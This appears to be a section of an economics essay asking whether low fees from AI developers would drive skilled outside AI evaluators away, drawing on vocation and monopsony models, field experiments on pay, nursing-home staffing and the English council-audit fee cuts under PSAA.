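The argument so far concerns what good work costs, but some evaluators will do good work for less than that. METR is among the most skilled evaluators, yet its reservation fee in money terms is zero. It takes no payment from developers because donors cover its salaries, so it would be willing to work for a buyer that paid nothing.

Heyes (2003), in *The Economics of Vocation*, turned this possibility into a general argument about why a badly paid nurse may be a good nurse. He supposes that some nurses have a vocation. They give better care than any contract could require and get a non-monetary benefit from the work, so they will accept a lower wage than someone with the same alternatives who doesn't care about nursing. The employer can't see who has a vocation. A higher wage attracts more people of both kinds, but mostly people without a vocation,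 because many of those with one were already willing to work.

In terms of evaluators, let π be the share of potential evaluators who have a vocation, *v* the value in money of the satisfaction they get from the work, and *G*(*x*) the share of people whose best alternative pays less than *x*. At a fee *F*, the share of willing evaluators who have a vocation is

π*G*(*F* + *v*) / [π*G*(*F* + *v*) + (1 − π)*G*(*F*)]

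Heyes proves that this share falls as the fee rises, provided the alternatives follow a log-concave distribution, a broad family that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 potential evaluators are devoted, meaning that they have a vocation for the work and get satisfaction from it worth $30,000 to them. Suppose also that the value of people's alternatives is spread evenly from nothing to $100,000. At a fee of $80,000, all 20 devoted evaluators and 64 of the other 80 are willing to work. At $40,000, 14 devoted evaluators and 32 others are willing. The cut raises the devoted share from 24% to 30% but loses six devoted evaluators, so a buyer that could recognise devotion would prefer the higher fee. Heyes similarly argues that raising nurses' wages would be less of a problem if employers could detect a vocation, for instance with psychological tests.

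His argument makes the strong assumption that good nurses are good because they are devoted, and that their quality is unrelated to what they could earn elsewhere. If quality depends on ability instead, and abler nurses get better offers elsewhere, the same cut in fees has the opposite effect on quality.

The table compares the two cases using the numbers above. In the middle column, devoted evaluators have a detection rate of 0.8 and the others 0.3. In the right-hand column, detection rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and each evaluator's alternative pays $100,000 times its detection rate. Devotion only makes evaluators willing to accept $30,000 less.

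| Fee | Evaluators willing, out of 100 | Average detection rate if devotion decides quality | Average detection rate if ability decides quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 84 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| $40,000 | 46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A buyer that counted the evaluators who left would get 38 in either case and couldn't tell from that whether quality had risen or fallen.

Both devotion and ability probably matter in AI evaluation, because an evaluator has to report flaws as well as find them. Finding flaws takes technical ability, which other employers will pay for. Reporting an unwelcome flaw takes some willingness to lose the client, and a devoted evaluator may be more willing. Low fees may therefore make evaluations less technically competent but no less honest, or even more honest.

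Other economists objected to Heyes. *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006), a reply in a nursing journal, rejects the case for keeping nurses' wages low. One difficulty is that a devoted nurse may have children to support and no other income. A very low wage selects people who can afford it as well as people who care, and at a wage of zero a hospital would have only volunteers. Good pay can also show staff that their employer values their work, which may strengthen their devotion. These objections apply to AI evaluators too, and a low fee could turn away gifted red-teamers who worry about AI but have a mortgage to pay.

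METR's salaries count against the idea that low pay selects the best people. METR describes its purpose as serving the public and ought to attract as many people with a vocation as any evaluator does, yet it advertises salaries of up to half a million dollars and still has vacancies. That figure is the top of the range, and some of its staff may have turned down more elsewhere. But the satisfaction of the work evidently doesn't make up for a very large difference in pay.

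In Heyes's model, working conditions also affect who takes the job. He supposes that nurses with a vocation get their satisfaction from time with patients and none from paperwork, so a hospital that fills their day with administration drives them away. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of time with patients may be the freedom to investigate and publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three new tiers of access do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. If such terms halved the satisfaction of the work in the example above, from $30,000 to $15,000, only 11 devoted evaluators in every 100 would accept a $40,000 fee, down from 14. A buyer that relies on devotion to keep its fees down therefore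 also needs to offer the conditions devoted people want.

Heyes is writing about people who want to do the good work themselves, as opposed to people who care about the result and would be equally happy to work in a bank and pay somebody else to do it. Many AI evaluators may be of the second kind, since they fear an AI catastrophe. They will stay in evaluation while they think it is the best way to prevent one. If they come to think evaluations are too narrow to prevent anything, they may join a developer's own safety team or go into politics, whatever the fee.

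### Experiments on pay and applicants

Three field experiments in public services have tested whether better rewards attract able people, devoted people or both. In each, the researchers varied what recruiters offered or advertised from place to place and compared the applicants.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme hiring development workers for poor municipalities. Recruitment sites advertised a monthly salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos, chosen at random. The higher salary attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and previous earnings and were no less public-spirited. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. This supports premise 2, because the most able applicants were the ones who needed the higher salary to apply, but it doesn't support Heyes.

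Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found a result closer to Heyes's prediction. The charity BRAC was recruiting for the new job of health promoter in more than 300 villages in Uganda, and candidates in different villages heard different accounts of how much they could expect to earn. Higher expected earnings brought in more applicants and filled more vacancies, but they discouraged the most public-spirited people, the kind who stayed longer in the job and did it better.

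This happened because candidates who heard about high earnings concluded that the job did less good for the community, which is not quite the reason Heyes gave. They knew nothing about the work, so they used the pay to judge it. Experienced AI evaluators know what the work involves, so this effect should be weaker among them, though a newcomer might well wonder why a developer was offering so much for a favourable-looking report.

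*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee, 2020) describes a national campaign to recruit community health workers in 48 districts of Zambia, which varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. Posters emphasised the chance of a career in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only among the less talented. The most talented applicants were as public-spirited as those who answered the service posters, and recruiters chose the most talented. The health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25%.

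Overall, the experiments favour premise 2 on ability. The Mexican and Zambian recruiters got more able people by offering more, and the people they hired were no less devoted. The Ugandan experiment shows that the opposite can happen, at least where the job is unfamiliar and devotion makes people better at it.

The recruiters in Zambia benefited because they could pick the talented applicants out of a pool that was less public-spirited on average. The Mexican programme also tested applicants' ability and personality. A buyer of evaluations that can't see quality can't select in this way. In Zambia it would have got the average applicant, who was less devoted, instead of the talented ones who did so well. Higher fees and better tests of evaluators therefore work best together, because a buyer that only raises the fee also pays poor evaluators more, and one that only improves its tests may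 have no good applicants to choose from.

The experiments studied who applies for a new job at different rewards. They don't show whether established evaluators leave when pay falls, which is what the argument about low fees depends on. The sums are also very different. The Mexican salaries came to a few hundred dollars a month, and a researcher choosing between METR and a developer may not respond in the same way as an applicant for one of those jobs.

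### What this means for mission-driven evaluators

The model can also include mission-driven evaluators such as METR. Suppose that one evaluator in ten has a detection rate of 0.9 and will work for nothing, and that the other nine follow the original rule, with reservation fees of $100,000 times their detection rates. Cutting the fee from $80,000 to $40,000 then lowers the average detection rate from 0.46 to 0.35, compared with a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 in the original model. The average is lowest at a fee of about $35,000. Below that, further cuts raise it because the ordinary evaluators who leave have detection rates below the average. At a fee of zero, only the mission-driven evaluators remain, and the average is 0.9.

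So a buyer that pays nothing could, in principle, get better evaluations than one that pays a little. A developer is roughly in the first buyer's position if its outside evaluators are all non-profits that refuse its money. A middling fee gives the worst results in this example because it is high enough to attract evaluators like Cedar but too low for any good evaluator that depends on fees for its income.

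But nine-tenths of the evaluators have gone by then, and the few that remain can't do all the work. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic, about a sixth of the staff it had in September. It would need a far larger staff to do the same for every leading developer, and it is already having trouble hiring. Once its staff are fully occupied, a developer that wants another evaluation has to find an evaluator that charges, and the fee matters to that evaluator.

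## What a single buyer does to the fee

A developer that has to pay for an evaluation would like to pay as little as possible. Competition from other buyers usually limits how low the fee can go, because an evaluator that dislikes one buyer's fee can look for another. Premise 3 of the argument about low fees is that there is only one buyer, and premise 4 is that this buyer sets a fee too low for good evaluators. A single buyer can pay less than competing buyers would, but whether it wants to depends on how much poor work harms it.

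### How a single buyer sets its fee

Suppose ten evaluators are equally good and one buyer values each evaluation at $100,000. The cheapest evaluator will work for $10,000, the next for $20,000, and so on up to $100,000. The buyer pays everyone it hires the same fee, so it has to raise the fee for all of them to attract one more.

| Evaluators hired | Fee for each | Total bill | Cost of adding the last one | Buyer's gain |
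|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $70,000 | $240,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| 6 | $60,000 | $360,000 | $110,000 | $240,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $190,000 | $0 |

Hiring a fifth evaluator adds $90,000 to the buyer's bill, because the buyer pays that evaluator $50,000 and also has to raise the fee for the other four from $40,000 to $50,000. That is less than the evaluation is worth. A sixth would add $110,000, which is more than it is worth, so the buyer stops at five. Four of the five evaluators it leaves out would have worked for less than $100,000.

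If a second buyer with the same needs appeared, it could hire the five away by offering $55,000. The first could then offer $60,000, and the fee would climb towards $100,000, the fee at which all ten would work. A single buyer therefore hires fewer evaluators and pays them less than competing buyers would.

How much less depends on how strongly supply responds to the fee. Let *V* be the value of the work, *F* the fee and *e* the percentage by which the number of willing evaluators grows when the fee rises by 1%. (Economists call *e* the elasticity of supply.) A slightly higher fee costs the buyer a little more on every evaluation it already buys, and gains it *V* − *F* on each extra one. These two effects balance when

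(*V* − *F*) / *F* = 1/*e*

which rearranges to

*F* = *V* × *e*/(1 + *e*)

In the example, the number of willing evaluators doubles when the fee doubles, so *e* is 1 and the buyer pays half of what the work is worth. If *e* were 3, the buyer would pay 75%. When evaluators have many other customers, most of them leave after even a small fee cut, so *e* is very large and the fee comes close to the full value.

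The formula assumes that every evaluator gets the same fee. But AI developers negotiate with evaluators separately, so a developer that knew each evaluator's reservation fee could pay exactly that. It would hire all ten for $550,000 in total and gain $450,000, and none would leave. However, a buyer that can't see quality is unlikely to know the reservation fees, because if better evaluators need higher fees, it could infer each evaluator's detection rate from its reservation fee.

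### What changes when the buyer can't see quality

If all evaluators are equally good, a low fee reduces only the number of evaluations the buyer gets. On the earlier schedule, where an evaluator's reservation fee is $100,000 times its detection rate, a low fee also reduces their quality. Each extra $2,000 on the fee raises the average detection rate by one percentage point, which is worth $3,000 to a buyer who would pay $300,000 for a detection rate of 1. The buyer's gain from each evaluation is therefore half the fee, *F*/2, or $20,000 at a fee of $40,000 and $50,000 at a fee of $100,000.

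This buyer pays $100,000, the highest fee that still improves the work, even though it has no rival and could hire an evaluator for $20,000. It satisfies premise 3 but not premise 4.

A buyer that wants only a certificate, by contrast, pays the lowest fee that attracts any evaluator. It may have promised the public an outside evaluation, and any clean report fulfills that promise. On this schedule the fee is close to zero, and the evaluator it attracts finds almost nothing. If a regulator admitted only evaluators with a detection rate of at least 0.4, the buyer would pay $40,000 and hire one that barely met that standard.

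Most real buyers probably care about quality somewhat. The straight-line schedule represents them badly because it leads a buyer to pay either the top fee or nothing, depending on whether a detection rate of 1 is worth more than $200,000 to that buyer. The table instead assumes that reservation fees rise with the square of the detection rate. It shows the fee that a buyer needing one evaluation would choose if it had no rivals, and the fee if several such buyers competed for scarce evaluators, bidding until an average evaluation was worth no more than its price.

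| Value of a detection rate of 1 to the buyer | Single buyer's fee | Average detection rate | Fee with competing buyers | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $14,000 | 0.19 | $56,000 | 0.38 |
| $300,000 | $56,000 | 0.38 | $150,000 | 0.50 |
| $600,000 | $100,000 | 0.50 | $300,000 | 0.50 |

The single buyer always pays less than competing buyers would, but its low fee reduces quality only in the first two rows. The $600,000 buyer pays a third of the competitive fee and still keeps every evaluator. So the loss of quality depends on the buyer's stake in quality as well as its power, and the stake can matter more. The fee also depends on how many evaluations the buyer wants. If the $300,000 buyer wanted as many as it could get, it would pay the full $100,000, because a higher fee would also attract more evaluators.

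A developer probably has less at stake than the public in finding a flaw. If the flaw harms strangers, the developer may bear only part of the harm, and finding it may delay a profitable release. Suppose that a detection rate of 1 is worth $150,000 to the developer and $600,000 to everyone affected, including the developer. The developer chooses a fee that gives an average detection rate of 0.19, whereas a buyer acting for everyone would choose one that gives 0.50. The developer in this example knows exactly which evaluators its fee drives away, so premise 4 doesn't require a buyer that misjudges the market.

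### Employers who refuse to cut pay

In 1975 the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory, announced that it would lay off 10% of its staff. The staff voted to take a 10% pay cut instead. Management refused, on the grounds that "the best workers would quit".

*Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages* (Weiss, 1980) models employers in this position. More able workers require higher wages, and the employer can judge each applicant's ability only imprecisely. It may therefore keep its wage up even when applicants are queuing for jobs, and offering to work for less doesn't improve an applicant's chances. The Stanford story illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody cut the pay and saw who left.

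Stiglitz (1987), in *The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price*, surveys work on labour, credit and product markets in which quality depends on price. He explains that higher pay may raise quality by attracting better applicants or by making the same people work harder. The lowest hourly wage may therefore not give the lowest cost per unit of useful work. An employer can lower that cost by raising the wage as long as each 1% increase raises productivity by more than 1%.

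For evaluations, the equivalent of a unit of useful work is a flaw found. On the straight-line schedule, a fee of $40,000 gives an average detection rate of 0.2, so the buyer needs five evaluations of flawed systems to find one flaw, at a cost of $200,000. At $80,000 it needs two and a half evaluations, which also cost $200,000, so the lower fee doesn't reduce the cost per flaw found.

Low fees become a more expensive way to find flaws once the buyer counts its own costs. Suppose the developer spends $50,000 in engineers' time to host each evaluator, however good the evaluator is. Each flaw found then costs $450,000 at the $40,000 fee, $325,000 at the $80,000 fee and $300,000 at the $100,000 fee. This gives a developer that opens its internal systems to outside evaluators a practical reason to want good ones.

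In the models of Weiss and Stiglitz, employers can't judge each applicant, but they know how average quality varies with pay. A developer may not know how the average quality of evaluators varies with the fee. It sees the saving from a lower fee at once, but discovers the flaws that evaluators missed much later or never. It may therefore cut the fee even though it has a large stake in quality, which makes premise 4 more plausible for AI evaluation than these models suggest.

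### How workers respond to pay online

Researchers can estimate *e* by varying pay and counting who accepts. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) does this for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and researchers post small tasks, often for a few cents each. It estimates *e* at about 0.1, so doubling the pay would hardly change the number of people willing to do a task.

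Dube and colleagues had two kinds of evidence. The first came from more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. They used machine learning to predict each batch's pay and how long it would stay on the site, based on its description and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted, but only slightly.

The other evidence came from five experiments that set pay at random. In one, 1,800 people who had asked to hear about future work were split into three equal groups, and each group could see only its own offer. The task was to judge whether a product review was favourable. At three cents, 357 of 600 people accepted, and at five cents 371 did, a 4% rise for two-thirds more pay. In another experiment, 68 of 131 people agreed to think up uses for a brick without pay.

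With *e* at 0.1, the formula gives a fee of 9% of the work's value. Dube and colleagues, who account separately for attracting and keeping workers, estimate that workers receive less than 20% of what they produce. Their estimate assumes that buyers fully use their power, which the experiments don't test.

The result is surprising because Mechanical Turk has many buyers. Dube and colleagues think the buyers may have power because workers have different tastes, and because jobs are hard to compare when the site doesn't let workers sort tasks by hourly pay. Counting buyers can therefore understate their power. For example, an evaluator that cares about biological weapons may not switch to testing office software even if another client pays 10% more.

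But AI evaluators are unlikely to be as indifferent to money as people deciding about three cents, because they have payrolls to meet and compare offers that cover several weeks of staff time. Dube and colleagues also looked only at whether people accepted the work, not at how well they did it. Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, discuss a puzzling finding from earlier research that paying online workers more did not improve their work. Designers of these tasks aim to make them easy enough for people of any skill level, so losing the most skilled workers may do little harm. The same could be true of the simplest contract red-teaming, such as rewording prompts from a list, but probably not of a search for hidden objectives.

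### A dominant payer in nursing homes

American nursing homes are closer to AI evaluation in that their quality is hard to judge and matters a great deal. Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, pays for most long-stay residents, and each state sets its own rates.

Hackmann (2019), in *Incentivizing Better Quality of Care*, estimated that a 10% increase in Pennsylvania's Medicaid rates would raise the number of skilled nurses per nursing home resident by 8.7%. That is 7.2 more minutes of care per resident per day, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Meeting the needs of the elderly* (2019). Nursing homes would keep about 45% of the extra money, but each dollar spent on higher rates would still pay for over seven times as many nurses as a dollar spent on bringing in new competitors.

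These figures come from simulations with a model that Hackmann fitted to data from 2000 to 2002, and Pennsylvania didn't raise all its rates by 10%. Homes in the model hire nurses because better staffing attracts residents, and higher rates make Medicaid residents worth attracting. This works only if families notice the staffing. An evaluator whose clients can't tell good work from bad has less reason to spend a higher fee on better work. Hackmann's result concerns homes that stay open and change their staffing, so it is evidence about how sellers adjust their quality, not about whether the best sellers leave first.

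Actual rates show a similar pattern. Miller, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*, compared 9,510 homes in 44 states, using data from 2018 and 2019. After allowing for differences between states, homes and residents, they found that homes with rates above $300 a day provided 0.52 more hours of nursing per resident per day than homes with rates of $175 or less. The average was 3.7 hours.

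Charitable and government nursing homes seemed to put more of the money into staff. Compared with the lowest rates, rates of $251 to $275 were associated with 0.58 more hours of nursing in these homes and 0.35 more in for-profit homes, though few homes had rates that high. If evaluators are similar, a higher fee may improve a non-profit's work more than a commercial firm's.

Miller and colleagues can't show that higher rates caused higher staffing. They argue that current staffing can't determine current rates, because states base rates on past costs or on standard prices. But a home that has long employed many nurses will also have high past costs, and may get a high rate for that reason. *Staffing subsidies and the quality of care in nursing homes* (2015) examined subsidies tied directly to spending on staff and found that they raised staffing by only about 1% on average, and by 2.7% in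 homes with few Medicaid residents. The subsidies may have been small, but these results are a reason not to assume that a 10% rise in fees always brings nearly 9% more staff.

The nursing-home figures also support premise 4 more directly. Two analyses that Miller and colleagues cite put Medicaid's average payment in 2019 at 83% and 86% of the cost of caring for its residents. A dominant payer that says it wants good care can evidently pay less than the care costs. The average home broke even because residents with other sources of payment made up the difference. Donors similarly pay METR's salaries, which lets developers get its work without paying for it.

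### How many buyers an AI evaluator has

AI evaluation has several potential buyers, so by a simple count it is not a monopsony. The White House accord alone has six corporate signatories that may want outside evaluators. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests models, has worked with the US AI Safety Institute on evaluations for model builders of any size, and mentions a network of such institutes in ten countries. Some of these institutes test models with their own staff, but they also compete with outside evaluators for qualified staff.

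Donors and investors provide still more money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, announced $40 million of new funding and grew from eight employees to about 30 within the year. These sums aren't fees from developers, but they are evidence against the idea that the best-known evaluators are short of money. They also help an evaluator cover its expenses while it turns down a poor offer.

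The count is less reassuring for any particular job, because an evaluator that wants to examine OpenAI's unreleased model has only OpenAI to ask. The evaluators are also so small that one client can dominate their work. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI took six people, which would have been about a third of its staff at the time of Brundage and colleagues' count. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the evaluator's worry about an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

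Experience can increase this dependence. An evaluator may spend months learning one developer's internal systems and writing tools for them, and few of those tools would be useful to a rival developer. The evaluator then has more to lose from ending the relationship than it did before the first contract, so the developer can offer a lower fee for the second.

An evaluation organisation's staff have more choice than the organisation does, because they can join another developer's safety team at a salary the buyer doesn't control. This limits how little any one developer can pay for skilled people. But it doesn't protect outside evaluation, because a researcher who joins a developer's safety team is no longer an outsider. Competition among developers for staff can make a low evaluation fee more damaging, since it raises what good evaluators could earn elsewhere.

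So premise 3 is roughly true of an unreleased model, most true of small evaluators that already depend on one client, and false of the general market for evaluators' skills. Some proposed reforms would make it true of the whole market. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so no developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But evaluators would have one main payer, like the firms that audit English councils, and the quality of their work would depend on whether the fund gave priority to avoiding missed flaws or to making its budget last.

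### Access as part of the price

Besides the fee *F*, a developer gives an evaluator access and the freedom to publish. If these are worth *A* in money to the evaluator, the evaluator takes the job when *F* + *A* is at least its reservation fee.

Good evaluators probably value access more, because they can find more with it. Suppose deep access and the freedom to publish are together worth $50,000 times an evaluator's detection rate, and reservation fees are again $100,000 times the detection rate. At a fee of $40,000, every evaluator with a detection rate up to 0.8 will accept. If the developer keeps the fee at $40,000 but withdraws the access and the right to publish, only those with rates up to 0.4 will accept. The average detection rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, as it did when the fee alone fell from $80,000 to $40,000.

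Restricting access also harms the work of the evaluators who stay, because even a skilled and dedicated evaluator will find fewer flaws in four days than in twenty.

Developers' greatest power over evaluators is their control of access to models. Governments, donors and investors can replace a fee, but only the developer can provide its unreleased model, and it can refuse unless a law compels it. METR's $71 million makes it less dependent on developers' money, but it needs their permission as much as before. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, including trade secrets and the risk of theft, and an evaluator can't easily tell whether a restriction is necessary or just suits the developer.

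Evaluators get some of their information informally. In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may lose information that no contract promised them but that they need for a careful investigation.

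### Pay cuts for contract workers

Reports of pay cuts come from the other end of the market, where companies hire thousands of contractors to label data, grade answers and test chatbots. In November 2025 Mercor, a recruiting company for AI work, ended a project called Musen and offered its contractors places on a new one at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24% cut, according to Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

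Musen had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and the new project was extremely similar, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Two workers said the offer gave steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours as reasons for the lower rate. A contractor whose hours had been irregular might earn more in a week at $16 an hour than at $21, so the cut in the hourly rate may overstate the loss of income.

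Contractors told Forbes that they had been labelling people and products in short videos from Meta's apps, which is not safety evaluation. A cut on this scale could still have tested the argument about low fees, because Mercor could have compared the error rates of the contractors who accepted $16 with those of the contractors who refused. None of the three reports gives any measure of quality.

Scale AI's case is closer to red-teaming, because the company had tested large developers' chatbots as well as supplying data. After Meta invested $14 billion in Scale, OpenAI and Google paused their work with it. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, based on internal correspondence and interviews with five current and former contractors, reported complaints about lower pay, long unpaid training and too little work, and said contractors were increasingly leaving. The newsletter Breaking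 Even This Week, a weak source for so large a change, reports that effective pay on Scale's Outlier platform fell from about $50 an hour to $20.

The loss of two major clients left Scale's contractors with fewer buyers for their work, which is what premise 3 describes. But pay also falls in a competitive market when demand drops, so the episode doesn't show that any buyer used its power. It's also unclear who left. The contractors with the best offers elsewhere may have gone first, as the argument about low fees predicts, or most of those who left may have run out of tasks. A platform could find out by giving its contractors the same planted flaws before and after a pay cut, and comparing the earlier scores of those who left with the scores of those who stayed.

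## English council audits under one purchaser

English council audits are much better documented than the pay cuts at Mercor and Scale. One company buys almost all of these audits, and public bodies publish the fees it pays, the dates of the audits and the results of inspections. Fees fell by about two-thirds, most audits ran late, two firms left, and the price of the work then more than doubled. The case is similar enough to the one described in the argument about low fees to be a useful test of it, although the audit firms had more power over the fee than sellers would have under a strict monopsony.

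### How PSAA buys an audit

Every English council needs an outside auditor for its annual accounts. A public body, the Audit Commission, used to arrange these audits, with its own staff doing about 70% of them and private firms the rest. In 2010 the government decided to abolish the Commission, hoping to save more than £50 million a year. Private firms have done every council audit in England since 2012/13, according to *Administrative Paralysis*, a University of Sheffield report by Brackley, Jose and colleagues.

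The Commission closed in 2015. Its successor as purchaser is Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a not-for-profit company that the Local Government Association set up. A council, police body or fire authority can appoint its own auditor or join PSAA's scheme for up to five years. For the period starting in 2023/24, 470 of the 475 eligible bodies joined, according to *Progress update* (2023) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. PSAA chooses the firm for each body, holds the contract and sets the fee, which the body pays.

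PSAA divides the work into lots and invites firms to bid for them. In its 2017 tender it gave half the marks to price and half to quality, so a firm could offset a weaker quality score with a lower price. In 2022 it reduced the weight of price to 20%.

PSAA then uses the bids to set "scale fees", the standard yearly fee for each council. It averages the firms' costs and gives every council the same percentage change from its previous fee, whichever firm it gets. If two firms each win half the work, one at 30% below the old price and the other at 16% below, every council's fee falls by 23%. A council inside the scheme therefore can't pay more to get a better auditor, or infer anything about its auditor from its fee.

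If an audit needs more work than the scale fee allows for, the firm can ask PSAA to approve an extra charge, called a fee variation.

### Fees from 2012 to 2018

Scale fees fell by 55% between 2012/13 and 2017/18, according to the Local Government Association's *Audit fees 2018/19*. PSAA then cut them by another 23% for 2018/19, the first year of the contracts from the 2017 tender. A council that paid £100,000 before these reductions would have paid £45,000 in 2017/18 and about £35,000 a year later. This agrees with PSAA's statement that most scale fees had fallen 65% from their 2011/12 level.

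Auditors' income fell by less than the fees did, because the old fees also paid for the Audit Commission. PSAA's *2018/19 audit fee scale* attributes part of the earlier reductions to the Commission cutting staff and activities before it closed. The last cut, of 23%, also included savings in PSAA's running costs, but most of it seems to have come from the firms, which had offered to do the work for less.

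The firms proposed these prices themselves, but a single purchaser can get a low fee without setting it. The 2017 tender covered nearly all of England's council audits at once, for five years, so a firm that bid too high could have been left with a team of council auditors and no council audits for them to do.

Few people objected to the cut at the time. PSAA's *Summary of response to 2018/19 consultation* counts 32 replies, when the scheme had 484 members. None fundamentally opposed the cut, though some raised its possible effect on audit quality. A year later, the Local Government Association's *Response to the consultation on 2019/20 scale of audit* welcomed the lower fees but said they should not affect the quality of the work. PSAA had also returned to its members a surplus worth about 15% of a year's fees, some of it left over from the Audit Commission.

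### Audits that arrived late

An audit is on time if the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts before the legal deadline for publishing them. The table gives the National Audit Office's figures for the share of audits that met the deadline, and the time between the deadlines for draft and audited accounts.

| Accounts for | Months to finish the audit | On time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 3 | 97% |
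| 2016/17 | 3 | 95% |
| 2017/18 | 2 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | 2 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | 3 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 2 | 9% |
| 2021/22 | 4 | 12% |

Brackley and colleagues put the share for 2022/23 at 1%. By 30 June 2024, auditors hadn't finished 446 (26%) of the 1,719 council audits for the five years from 2018/19. A few councils had been waiting as long as five years.

Late audits do harm because councils start planning the next year's budget in the autumn and want to know by then whether last year's figures were right. The delays also held up the accounts of central government departments whose staff belong to local pension funds. For the detection rate, a flaw that an auditor reports three years late is closer to a missed flaw than to a found one. The same is true of a flaw that an AI evaluator reports after the model's release.

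The firms lost little by finishing late. Until 2023/24 they invoiced every quarter, so councils often paid the whole fee before the auditor signed off. PSAA says it has no power to set a deadline for the audit opinion in the contract. Under the newer contracts, payment is due only after firms reach milestones, but Brackley and colleagues point out that the final payment still comes before the audit is complete.

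### What inspectors found

Inspections also found problems with the quality of the audits, which lateness alone doesn't show. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, inspects and grades a sample of the larger local audits in England. The share that needed no more than limited improvement fell from 64% in 2018/19 to 40% in 2019/20, according to the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021). The FRC called the results concerning and found weaknesses in several areas, including the auditors' work on property values and their response to the risk of fraud.

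The share then rose to 70% in 2021 and stayed there in 2022. So the inspection results improved while punctuality collapsed.

These samples are small. The 40% was 6 of 15 audits, and the 70% in 2022 was 14 of 20. Even if quality had not changed, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The FRC had also picked more high-risk audits in 2019/20 than before. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, which reviews the smaller audits, was satisfied with 11 of the 12 it reviewed that year and 15 of 17 in 2022.

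The most likely explanation is that the firms let audits run late to protect their quality. Nobody fined firms for late audits, but the FRC could punish them for poor ones, and in January 2022 it fined a firm £250,000 over a poor audit, its first such penalty in local audit. Firms also told the National Audit Office that they cared more about meeting professional standards than about the deadline.

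In England, the most visible damage was that audits were late, whereas low fees are expected to produce worse work that buyers don't notice. Inspections may explain the difference, since a firm that expects its files to be checked has a reason not to skimp on the work. AI evaluators have no such inspector, so an underpaid evaluator has more reason to deliver a thin report on time.

### Why the price more than doubled

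In September 2020, Sir Tony Redmond published a government-commissioned review of local audit. According to Brackley and colleagues, he found that fees were at least 25% lower than the work required. He thought the fee structure did not let auditors do their job entirely satisfactorily, though he didn't question their professionalism. A parliamentary committee agreed in 2021 that fees were no longer related to the cost of the work.

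PSAA then had to buy five more years of audits. *Lessons Learned Review* (Machin, Austin and Herbert, 2023), which PSAA commissioned, reports that the first round of bids in 2022 covered only about 90% of the work. Coverage reached 96.5% by August and 99.5% by October, after an extra tender. PSAA also told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150%.

Brackley and colleagues report that the average scale fee rose by 238% between 2022/23 and 2023/24, while PSAA puts the rise at 151%. Both figures are right. The 2022/23 fee left out work that had since become routine and that firms were charging for separately. PSAA added this work to the old fee before measuring the increase.

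Suppose a council's old scale fee was £100,000. The two percentages together imply about £35,000 of extra work, which makes the true starting point about £135,000. An increase of 151% takes that to about £338,000, which is 238% more than the original £100,000. The price of a given amount of auditing therefore rose by 151%, which is the better figure for judging whether the old price was too low. An audit director's hourly rate for extra work rose by the same proportion, from £165 to £414.

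Either figure is far more than Redmond's finding seems to call for, since a 33% rise corrects a fee that is 25% too low. He did say "at least" 25%, and costs had grown since 2020, but these are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Machin and colleagues report that firms raised their bids because they didn't know which councils they would get or how the work might change over five years. With so few bidders, a firm could also ask for more with little risk of losing. Winning auditors back seems to cost much more than keeping them would have.

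PSAA said it couldn't negotiate the increase. The single buyer in the earlier example kept its fee down by hiring only five of the ten evaluators, but PSAA can't buy fewer audits. It must by law appoint an auditor for every body that joins its scheme, and it has no public auditor to fall back on. A firm that knows this can hold out for a high price.

PSAA was the main purchaser in both tenders. In 2017 firms competed for the work and the price fell by nearly a quarter, but in 2022 PSAA got too few bids and the price more than doubled. So having one buyer (premise 3) leads to a low fee (premise 4) only if the buyer can do without some of the sellers. An AI developer can usually do without any particular evaluator, unless a law or a promise obliges it to have one.

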